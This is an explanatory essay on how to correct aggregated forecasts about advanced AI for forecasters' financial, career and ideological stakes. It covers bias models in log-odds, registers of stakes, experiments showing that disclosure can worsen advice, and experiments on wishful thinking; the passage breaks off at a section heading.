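# Correcting for forecasters' personal stakes when aggregating predictions about advanced AI

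## What a personal stake is and why averaging does not remove its effect

Most published forecasts about advanced AI combine many people's answers into a single figure for policymakers, investors or the press. For example, research institutes survey computer scientists, and online platforms collect probabilities from volunteers. Many of these forecasters have a personal stake in the subject because they own shares in AI companies, work for them, or have built careers on the view that AI is close, dangerous or overhyped. Correcting for personal stakes means estimating how far those interests have shifted the combined figure, then either shifting it back or stating the extra uncertainty.

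A panel survey shows the problem on a small scale. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked AI company staff, academics, policy specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance by the end of 2030 at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. The published median was 20%.

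The different kinds of expert and the superforecasters gave broadly similar answers, so job titles did not explain the split. High and low forecasters differed partly in how they treated a statement from an interested party. Many high forecasters cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Low forecasters mostly did not mention the statement, and a few dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. In effect, panelists were already correcting for Hassabis's stake, each by their own unstated rule, and the median mixed those rules together.

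### Forecasts, aggregates and stakes

A forecast of this kind is a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. An aggregate is one forecast made from many, usually by taking a mean or a median. The choice between them affects the result. For forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 20% and the mean is 30%.

A personal stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses through the outcome, the forecast or its publication. It can involve money, career, standing, ideology or hope. An outcome stake depends on what happens in the world. For example, shares in a chip maker are worth more if AI advances quickly, whatever their owner tells a survey. A report stake depends on what the forecaster says, which can win or lose them attention, funding or an employer's approval. One person can hold both, and the two can conflict. A safety researcher may dread the early arrival of powerful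 AI but get grants more easily when people expect it.

Having a stake is a fact about a forecaster's position, and it doesn't establish that the stake has changed their forecast. It is much harder to determine whether the stake has changed the forecast, and by how much, than to determine whether the forecaster has one.

Measuring such a change in percentage points works badly. Subtracting a ten-point bias from a forecast of 5% gives a negative probability, and a one-point rise matters far more at 1%, where it doubles the risk, than at 50%. Statisticians therefore often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 20% has −1.39 and one of 80% has +1.39. Log-odds can take any value, so adding or subtracting a bias always leaves a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about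 1.65, which turns 2% into 3.3%, 20% into 29%, 50% into 62% and 90% into 94%.

### Four reasons why people with a stake forecast differently

People with a stake may forecast differently from people without one for four reasons: motivated reasoning, strategic reporting, selection effects and better information. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI would automate AI research. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Several participants offered explanations for this difference, which between them included most of the four reasons.

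Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, without noticing it. An engineer with stock options accepts a report of a jump in a benchmark score, but on reading about a failed product, looks for special circumstances to explain the failure. A professor who has spent ten years calling AI overhyped does the reverse. Both believe their distorted forecasts, so even complete anonymity would not change their answers.

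Strategic reporting is when a forecaster deliberately states a figure that differs from the one they believe. Skeptical participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics face the opposite pressure. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in a self-sustaining loop) risked looking like a crackpot, and a company researcher described academic settings where people avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. These are mostly remarks about other people's incentives, so they are evidence that the motive exists but not of how often anyone acts on it.

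Selection can bias a group's forecasts even when every member reasons well and answers honestly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that people's views on AI depend partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so its members lean toward early dates. This lean does harm only when some groups contribute more predictions than others. In a collection of public predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts counted 29 from AI researchers of various kinds and 12 from futurists and everyone else.

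Selection happens a second time when people decide whether to answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 participants, and found seven of them by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Such a search was unlikely to find people who had never taken the idea seriously enough to write about it.

Selection also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Someone who already expects rapid progress has a good reason to buy shares in an AI company or take a job at one, and in that case the forecast came before the stake. So if shareholders give higher probabilities than other people, that alone does not show that owning shares changed anyone's judgment.

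The last reason is better information, which is hard to separate from the stake because both come with the same job. People inside an AI company see unreleased models and unpublished results. One interviewee attributed the gap between companies and universities largely to first-hand experience of how fast things had moved and how many earlier objections had turned out false. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes company leaders as selected for optimism and needing to raise funding, but also as having the best view of the next generation of systems. The review puts some weight on every group it covers, which is reasonable but not very precise.

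Motivated reasoning, strategic reporting and selection effects all call for a correction, but a correction that also removes better information makes the aggregate worse. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) illustrates this risk with two honest experts. One knows nothing and says 50%. The other has learned the outcome and says either 0% or 100%. The simple average is 25% or 75%, only halfway between 50% and the correct answer. Always following the more extreme forecast does even worse than averaging in the worst case, because the less informed expert can be the more extreme one.

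On the Millennium Prize question, the panel's median forecast for the end of 2027 was 10%. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven prize problems, found together with the company's model Claude. Two organizations behind the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Panelists who had dismissed company statements as self-interested ignored useful evidence on this question.

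This is limited evidence because it comes from one question, and some high forecasters were right for a poor reason, since Hassabis was talking about a different company and a different problem. The question's formal status is also not quite settled. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Some panelists had given low forecasts because they expected the prize rules to cause a delay.

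### Why averaging leaves the bias in place

A simple model separates what averaging can fix from what it cannot. In log-odds, each forecaster's report is

report = truth + shared bias + individual noise

"Truth" here means the log-odds that a well-informed forecaster with no stake would give, not the eventual yes or no. The shared bias is an error that many forecasters make in the same direction. The individual noise differs from person to person and is zero on average. For example, one forecaster may have misread the question, and another may have just seen an impressive demonstration.

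Averaging the reports of n forecasters leaves the truth and the shared bias exactly where they were. Only the noise shrinks. If the noise of one forecaster has standard deviation σ and the forecasters err independently, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√n. Writing b for the shared bias, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose 100 forecasters share a bias of 0.5, and each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. Averaging their forecasts reduces the noise to 1.0/√100 = 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.5. The typical error of the average is therefore √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51, nearly all of it from the bias. The same calculation gives the following errors for other panel sizes.

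| Forecasters | Noise left in the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Going from one forecaster to ten cuts the error almost in half. Going from 100 to 1,000 is hardly worth the postage.

The larger panel can also mislead. If the truth is 20%, the 100 forecasters will average about 29%. A 95% range calculated in the usual way from the spread of their answers will run from roughly 25% to 33%, which excludes the truth. The spread reflects noise but not the shared bias, because shifting every answer equally leaves the distances between them unchanged. Using the median instead of the mean does not help either. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it still shifts when all the answers do.

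*Experts' earning forecasts* compares analysts' average prediction of company earnings with the actual results and finds an average error of around 10%, even one month before the announcement. The error varied a good deal over time, nearly disappearing in the mid-1990s and growing again during the internet bubble, so it is risky to treat any bias as constant.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists as a strength of crowd forecasting that aggregation in theory cancels individual biases. This is right when upward and downward biases are equal, so a panel with as many people who gain from high forecasts as from low ones might come out near the truth. But that balance depends on who is invited. If 70 panelists lean upward by 0.5 in log-odds and 30 lean downward by 0.5, the average is off by +0.2. If 30 lean upward and 70 downward,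 it is off by −0.2. When the true probability is 20%, the first panel's aggregate is 23% and the second's is 17%.

The natural remedy is to remove the bias before averaging. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes aggregation as two steps, removing any bias from the forecasts and then combining them. It concentrates on the second step, but when the forecasters on a panel share a stake, most of the difficulty is in the first.

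The model has no term for how much each forecaster knows, so an insider's better information would look the same as an insider's bias, because both move the report away from everyone else's. Researchers can separate the two when they have outcomes to check forecasts against. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this for language models trained to forecast, dividing each gain in accuracy into the parts that come from less bias, more information and less noise. One training method stood out for reducing bias and another for adding information.

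### Why AI is a hard case

The outcomes of the AI questions that people care about most are not yet known. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On those estimates, nobody will be able to score the answers for two decades. Even then, the scoring will depend on the forecasters, because the question asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists.

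Other questions may never resolve. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on certain tasks by 2027. If that condition isn't met, the forecasts can't be scored. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field, and note that experts cannot have a track record on AGI itself. Short-term forecasts do resolve and are useful, but someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may not be accurate about 2045.

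The other difficulty is finding forecasters without a stake to use as a comparison. In medicine, a reviewer can compare company-funded studies with publicly funded ones, but in AI, almost everyone who follows the technology closely has some stake in it. Company staff hold equity, academics have reputations and grants, and staff at safety nonprofits have jobs that depend on the danger being real. Superforecasters have less at stake, but 80,000 Hours points out that they also tend to know less about AI. Investment can also reflect a forecast, but it is not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timing.

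A more sophisticated formula cannot make up for this either. Arieli and colleagues prove that when many honest experts hold separate pieces of evidence, and the person combining their forecasts does not know what probability they started from, no rule can guarantee a result much better than answering 50% every time. Suppose a thousand experts all say 30%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence for the event, and together they have a great deal. If they started from 50%, the same answers are strong evidence against it. This is a worst-case result, and real aggregators usually know something about the starting point. But it holds even for experts with no stakes. Stakes add another unknown, the size of the bias, which has to be estimated from information outside the forecasts.

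The aggregator therefore starts by listing each forecaster's stakes and the direction in which they bias the forecast, then judges their likely effect using experiments, older fields with long records, and AI forecasts that have resolved. Next, the aggregator asks questions in ways that weaken the influence of a stake, and weights and adjusts the answers. Finally, the aggregator publishes the corrected figure next to the uncorrected one.

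## Listing each forecaster's stakes and the direction in which they push

A register of stakes has one line for each stake that each forecaster holds. The aggregator describes the stake, classes it as an outcome stake or a report stake, and notes its rough size compared with the person's other wealth or job prospects. For each question, the aggregator also marks how they expect the stake to shift the person's probability: a plus for up, a minus for down, and a question mark if the direction is unclear. The aggregator has stakes too, and the register needs to include them.

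### Money

Shares and options in AI companies are often the largest stakes on the list and the easiest to document. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) calculates that employees' stock options and restricted stock units (shares that employees receive after staying long enough) were worth about $232.5 billion at that price. That is an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts the total above $270 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

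The average is a poor guide to any one person's holdings. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings of more than $10 million, which leaves many with less. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, counts at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. The seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The aggregator should therefore ask each forecaster about their holdings, and can offer bands, since someone unwilling to state a figure may still tick "more than half of my wealth".

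These sums are large enough that even small shifts in expectations matter. If disappointing progress cut that closing price by 10%, the average employee would lose about $5 million on paper. But an ordinary employee's anonymous survey answer doesn't move the share price, so equity biases such answers mostly through motivated reasoning. Chief executives can move the price with their forecasts, because investors trade on what they say.

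OpenAI is not publicly listed, but it was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its staff can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale or they find a private buyer. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*). Former employees sit on many forecasting panels as independents, so the register has to cover past employers too.

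It also helps to know whether a forecaster has passed up a chance to sell. The same report describes an Anthropic share sale earlier in 2026 in which staff sold less than the $5–6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted, possibly because some expected a better price after the stock market listing. Someone who keeps shares they could have sold has a stake, but has also acted on a forecast.

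Forecasters who promise to give their equity away keep a stake in its value. Fore reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. A donor who cares about the causes still wants the shares to rise, and so do the charities that expect the donations. A safety nonprofit among them would have a reason to hope that AI companies prosper, as well as its better-known reason to stress the dangers.

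Some forecasters invest other people's money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and then started an investment fund with the same name. A fund manager earns returns if the fund's bets succeed, which is an outcome stake, and earns fees from clients whom a striking forecast may attract, which is a report stake. The direction of the outcome stake depends on the fund's positions, because a fund can also bet against companies. Large funds in the United States must publish their holdings of listed shares every quarter, but these filings omit short positions.

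Shares in chip makers push a forecaster in the same direction as shares in AI companies. Almost anyone with a pension owns some of these shares through index funds, so a register of every exposure would list nearly everyone on the panel as having a stake. A workable rule is to record such shares only to the extent that they make up more of a person's portfolio than of a broad index fund.

### Careers and reputations

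For people employed by AI companies, the aggregator should ask whether the employer reviews what they publish and whether they expect to work in the industry again. For people at safety organizations, the aggregator should ask what would happen to their funding if the danger came to look small or distant. Academics known as skeptics have invitations, readers and sometimes book contracts that depend on their skepticism. Field and colleagues found pressures of this kind in both companies and universities through their interviews.

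The register should also list funders, because their stakes can differ from those of the people they pay. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. A safety researcher on one of its grants would have a career that depends on the danger from AI being real, while the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI doing well.

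A public forecast gives the forecaster a stake in staying close to it, which can push later estimates up or down. The aggregator therefore needs to record the earlier figure and its exact wording, because people can defend a forecast by changing what they say it was about. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model resembling a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In early 2025 he wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. Critics thought the predicted date kept moving later. Others replied, with some support from the wording, that talking like an educated person and doing original science are different achievements.

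### Hopes, fears and politics

Some people hope that advanced AI will cure ageing in time for them or their parents, or that it will end poverty. Others fear that it will kill everyone. No filing lists these stakes, and most forecasters will deny being biased if asked directly. More useful questions are whether the forecaster would be glad or sorry if the event happened by the stated date, and whether they have arranged their life around it, for example by changing careers, saving less or putting off having children. A later section examines the historical record on whether people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes.

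Political views matter too. A person who dislikes technology companies may dismiss every claim of progress as advertising, and a person who thinks regulation ruins industries has a reason to think AI's dangers are unlikely.

### The expected signs

The table shows which way each stake should push a forecast, judging from incentives alone. "Arrival" means the probability that AGI exists by a given date, so a plus indicates an earlier expected arrival. "Catastrophe" means the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and "economic effect" means the probability of unusually fast growth.

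| Stake | Arrival | Catastrophe | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies or chip makers | + | − | + |
| Running a fund that invests in AI | + | ? | + |
| Job at an AI company, apart from equity | + | ? | + |
| Job at a safety organization | + | + | ? |
| Reputation as an AI skeptic | − | − | − |
| Past public forecast | toward the past figure | toward the past figure | toward the past figure |
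| Hope for longer life or abundance | + | − | + |
| Fear of extinction | ? | ? | ? |
| Hostility to technology companies | − | ? | ? |

A question mark means that two plausible pressures oppose each other. Fear may make a person avoid the evidence, which lowers their estimate, or search for threats, which raises it. An employee on a company's safety team has a job that depends on there being danger, but their colleagues in sales would rather not discuss it. A fund manager would lose everything in a catastrophe but may gain clients by describing AI as powerful enough to cause one. Someone hostile to technology companies may expect them to cause mass unemployment or expect their products to fail.

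The table's minus sign for shareholders on catastrophe is open to dispute, because many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is some evidence against that view. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He also thinks its core business plan depends on AI that improves AI. His reading suggests that Anthropic stressed rapid progress over disaster when addressing investors, which fits the signs in the table. However, this is one reader's view of one company's document.

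Many forecasters will have both pluses and minuses in the same column. Adding them up would treat all stakes as equally strong, so it is better to leave the line as "mixed" until there is evidence about how strong each stake is.

### The objection that a motive can explain anything

Critics often say that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk from AI being high. The standard answer is that AI developers gain from playing the risk down, and that anyone could make the same accusation against people who study nuclear war or climate change. Critics can also attribute a high estimate to funding and a low one to a wish to seem respectable, so citing a motive doesn't explain why a researcher gave one estimate rather than the other.

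This objection is right about motives that people find after reading the forecast. It is much weaker if the aggregator writes down the expected direction of the bias beforehand, because that prediction can turn out to be wrong. Suppose an aggregator lists six groups with stakes and predicts whether each will come out above or below a comparison group. Choosing the directions after seeing the forecasts would guarantee six correct answers. If the directions were chosen beforehand, stakes had nothing to do with forecasts, and each group were equally likely to land on either side, all six predictions would be correct only 1 time in 64, or 1.6% of the time.

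Recording each stake's expected direction in advance tests only whether the groups differ in that direction. Even if every prediction is right, the stakes may not have caused the differences, since selection effects and better information can produce the same pattern. If the aggregator cannot decide on a direction in advance, the question mark stays in the table, and the stake can justify a wider range around the estimate but not a shift in it.

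The direction in which a stake pushes is most informative when the forecast goes the other way. If a large shareholder in AI companies gives a low probability of early AGI, the shares cannot have made it low. If they had any effect, they raised the estimate, and the person's undistorted estimate would be even lower.

### Three disputed cases

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing put at risk his equity, which he described as most of his family's net worth. OpenAI later withdrew the threat to take the equity, so he may still own some of it. In 2025 he was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company much like OpenAI automates its own research and builds superhuman AI within a few years.

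One critic argued that the scenario repeatedly resolves uncertain questions in the way most valuable to OpenAI. For example, it assumes that success on benchmarks will carry over into faster research. The critic thought that someone who has spent years inside a company, surrounded by people working out how it can win, keeps seeing the field from the company's position even after a public quarrel with it. The critic did not accuse Kokotajlo of shilling and thought his remaining shares hardly mattered. Defenders answered that most of the main authors had never worked at an AI company, that Kokotajlo had published similar views before he joined OpenAI, and that his willingness to lose millions for the right to speak freely made financial bias unlikely.

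The defenders have the stronger argument about money. Kokotajlo's refusal is about as strong as evidence gets that a financial stake does not control what someone says. The earlier writings are also evidence against the idea that OpenAI gave him his general outlook, though they are weaker evidence against the claim about the scenario's details. In a register of stakes, his equity would get a small plus for arrival, and his reputation as the author of a famous forecast with a year in its title would get more weight.

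In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length on the risk of AI seeking power, announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A critic asked why he would accept equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and wrote that it could bias his judgment or simply make his interests differ from the world's. He weighed this against what the money could do for charities, his family and his own freedom to leave, and decided to accept the equity for the time being and keep the question open.

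Another employee thought that the equity made almost no difference. This person had pledged half of it to charity and could not recall ever thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. The employee also argued that colleagues' much larger holdings would go to similar causes, so giving up one person's shares would barely change the incentive. Friends, a secure job and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco seemed to this employee to distort people's thinking far more. Critics replied that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. They are right, because motivated reasoning by definition goes unnoticed. They added that if social pressure is the stronger influence, people should guard against it and also give up the equity.

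Neither side had a measurement, and introspection will not provide one. The register therefore needs a line for social surroundings that records where forecasters live and whether most of their friends work in the AI industry or in AI safety.

The dispute over Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data and forecasts about AI, concerned stakes that people might acquire later. In 2025 three of its researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. People who worry about AI risk had supported Epoch as a neutral source, and felt it had trained staff for a company that would speed AI up. Some wanted Epoch to hire people who would not go on to profit from the AI boom. An opponent answered that if an institute hires only people committed to the view that timelines are short and risk is high, its forecasts will repeat that view.

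One proposed compromise was to hire people with varied beliefs but hold them to strict norms about what they do afterwards. The opponent thought that contracts enforcing this would be onerous and probably illegal, and that a social norm strong enough to work would drive away nonconformists and so narrow the range of views again. The objection to strong norms seems right, but requiring people only to disclose outside job discussions and investments would exclude far fewer of them.

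The founders' own forecasts don't match what their stakes would lead us to expect. In an Epoch podcast from around that time, Ege Erdil, one of the three, said sustained economic growth above 5% a year was more than 30 years away, and guessed that his co-founder Matthew Barnett would say 15 or 20. A register would have given both men a plus for economic effect, yet Erdil's answer was strikingly late by the standards of the field. The aggregator should keep mismatches like this in the register.

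### Existing disclosure rules

An aggregator can borrow from other fields' written disclosure rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a form on which authors list all support for their paper, plus related interests from the previous 36 months. These interests include grants, consulting fees, travel, patents, unpaid board positions and shares. Journals generally publish the answers. The form does not require amounts, so readers can't tell a small shareholding from a large one.

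The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes further by letting a committee decide whether a conflict of interest rules someone out. Its authors file confidential disclosures, and the panel can make exceptions for people whose expertise it cannot replace. The policy separates conflicts of interest from bias, which it treats as a strongly held view from which the person gains nothing. The IPCC handles bias by putting people with different views on the same team. Most hopes and fears about AI would count as bias under this definition, so an aggregator who copied only the rule on conflicts would miss them.

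The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Limiting shared affiliations is useful for forecasting panels, because colleagues often have the same stake.

A good register would combine the ICMJE's detailed questions and look-back period with the IPCC's attention to strongly held views and the UN's cap on affiliations. It would also record the size of each stake and the direction in which it is expected to push the forecast, both of which these rules leave out.

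### What happens when people disclose their stakes

Experiments have found that disclosing stakes can make advice less accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full design. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away while holding an adviser's written suggestion, and they earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value.

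In one condition, the researchers also paid advisers for the estimator's accuracy and told estimators so. In the other two, they paid advisers more when the estimator guessed too high, but told the estimator this in only one. Advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
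|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when their conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their errors grew, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

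With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, within two cents of the truth, even though individual guesses became less accurate. An aggregator who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that disclosure improved the guesses. The average was close by luck, because most participants undervalued the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset that error.

Cain acknowledges this weakness, and a second experiment avoided it by using local house prices, which participants could judge fairly well. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when the conflict of interest was hidden and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), a review of this research, reports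 that estimators again earned less with disclosure.

The researchers proposed two explanations for how advisers behave after a disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. According to the review by Loewenstein and colleagues, the evidence for moral licensing was strong, as participants judged misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained.

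Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In another experiment in the review, advisers earned a prize if a second person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know of the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The effect was much weaker when an outside source revealed the conflict privately. An aggregator working at a desk feels little of this pressure, but someone who interviews a famous forecaster in person may feel a lot.

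Other experiments have found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners could punish advisers or learn from repeated feedback. Cain and Banker (2020) review several of these in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They object that advisers in these studies often gave figures outside a range they knew to be correct, so everyone could see that they had lied, whereas real advisers can nearly always claim to have meant what they said. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a past result to defend. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which is normal because the usual rules don't require disclosing that kind of stake.

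The objection remains strong for AI. Nobody can show today that a forecast of AGI by 2045 is a lie, so the conditions under which disclosure worked are mostly missing. Forecasts about next year's benchmarks come closer to meeting them, because outcomes are known soon and forecasters have reputations to lose.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, describe studies of laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A federal law hardly changed the average payment but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. Deck and Tracy also ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete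 for clients.

Aggregators still need a register, because they cannot correct for stakes they do not know about. Asking for the forecast before the stakes gives forecasters less opportunity to feel that disclosure frees them to slant the forecast, though no experiment described here tested that order. Public filings and employment records are better still where they exist, because the forecaster does not have to disclose anything.

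Aggregators should write down a rough estimate of their own before reading the forecasts, because they will probably still be swayed by a forecast even if they know about the forecaster's shares. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to push their answer up, or down, made no significant difference to how much it shifted their estimates.

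## Judging the size of the bias: experiments that assign stakes at random

A register of stakes gives the aggregator the direction of each likely bias but not its size. Estimating the size by comparing people who have a stake with people who don't can mislead. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) that hope may not explain the difference. What voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both their preference and their expectation, and some may have backed Roosevelt because they thought he would win.

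Lawyers' predictions about their own cases raise the same difficulty. They tend to favor the client, but Spamann (2024), reviewing research on bias in legal roles, cites the objection that lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

Assigning stakes at random separates their effect from the effects of selection and better information. If a coin toss decides who gains from a high number and who gains from a low one, the two groups will on average have the same knowledge, temperament and earlier opinions, so a systematic gap between their forecasts must come from the stake. If participants' forecasts also affect their pay only through a bonus for accuracy, they have little reason to misreport, and most of the remaining gap is motivated reasoning.

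### Hoping for a price and fearing a shock

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, ran an experiment of this kind with 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. Each student saw 12 charts of past prices, which the instructions described as wheat prices, and predicted the price on a later day. The price could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if it was high, and "bakers" earned more if it was low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy.

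Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average, with a standard error of £123. The gap is statistically significant but small, at less than 4% of the price range. After allowing for differences between charts, a student's group accounted for only about 2% of the variation in predictions.

The true gap in beliefs may have been somewhat larger, because students could use the bonus as insurance. A farmer who predicts a low price collects the bonus when the crop sells badly. Mayraz left out of the main analysis thirteen students who admitted to sometimes deliberately reporting a figure above or below their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

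According to *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to repeat the result but found that participants leaned toward pessimism instead. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that most earlier experiments had found little wishful thinking because they offered prizes, when fear might be the stronger motive. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants in all.

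In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt could bring a mild electric shock. When the patch had that tilt, the shock followed one time in three, whatever they answered. Someone who hopes not to have seen that tilt will tend to report the other one, and so will make more mistakes when the shock is possible. The next three experiments used 1,054 online participants, replaced the shocks with losses of money, and varied the visual task.

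Across these four experiments, people identified 78.1% of the safe patterns correctly but only 69.8% of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 4 percentage points with shocks and ranged from 4 to 17 points with losses. People also differed fairly consistently in how they leaned. A person's lean in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their lean in the other half, and some people consistently leaned toward the bad outcome. An average correction for a group will therefore be wrong for many of its members.

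The fifth experiment offered 600 people the same possible earnings but described them as losses to half the group and as gains to the other half. The loss group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The gain group showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction, possibly because some people used the accuracy bonus as insurance.

The question mark for fear in the table of expected signs should stay. Fear lowered the perceived chance of the bad outcome in these experiments, but participants could not search for threats, as a frightened reader of AI news can.

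### Experiments that found little or nothing

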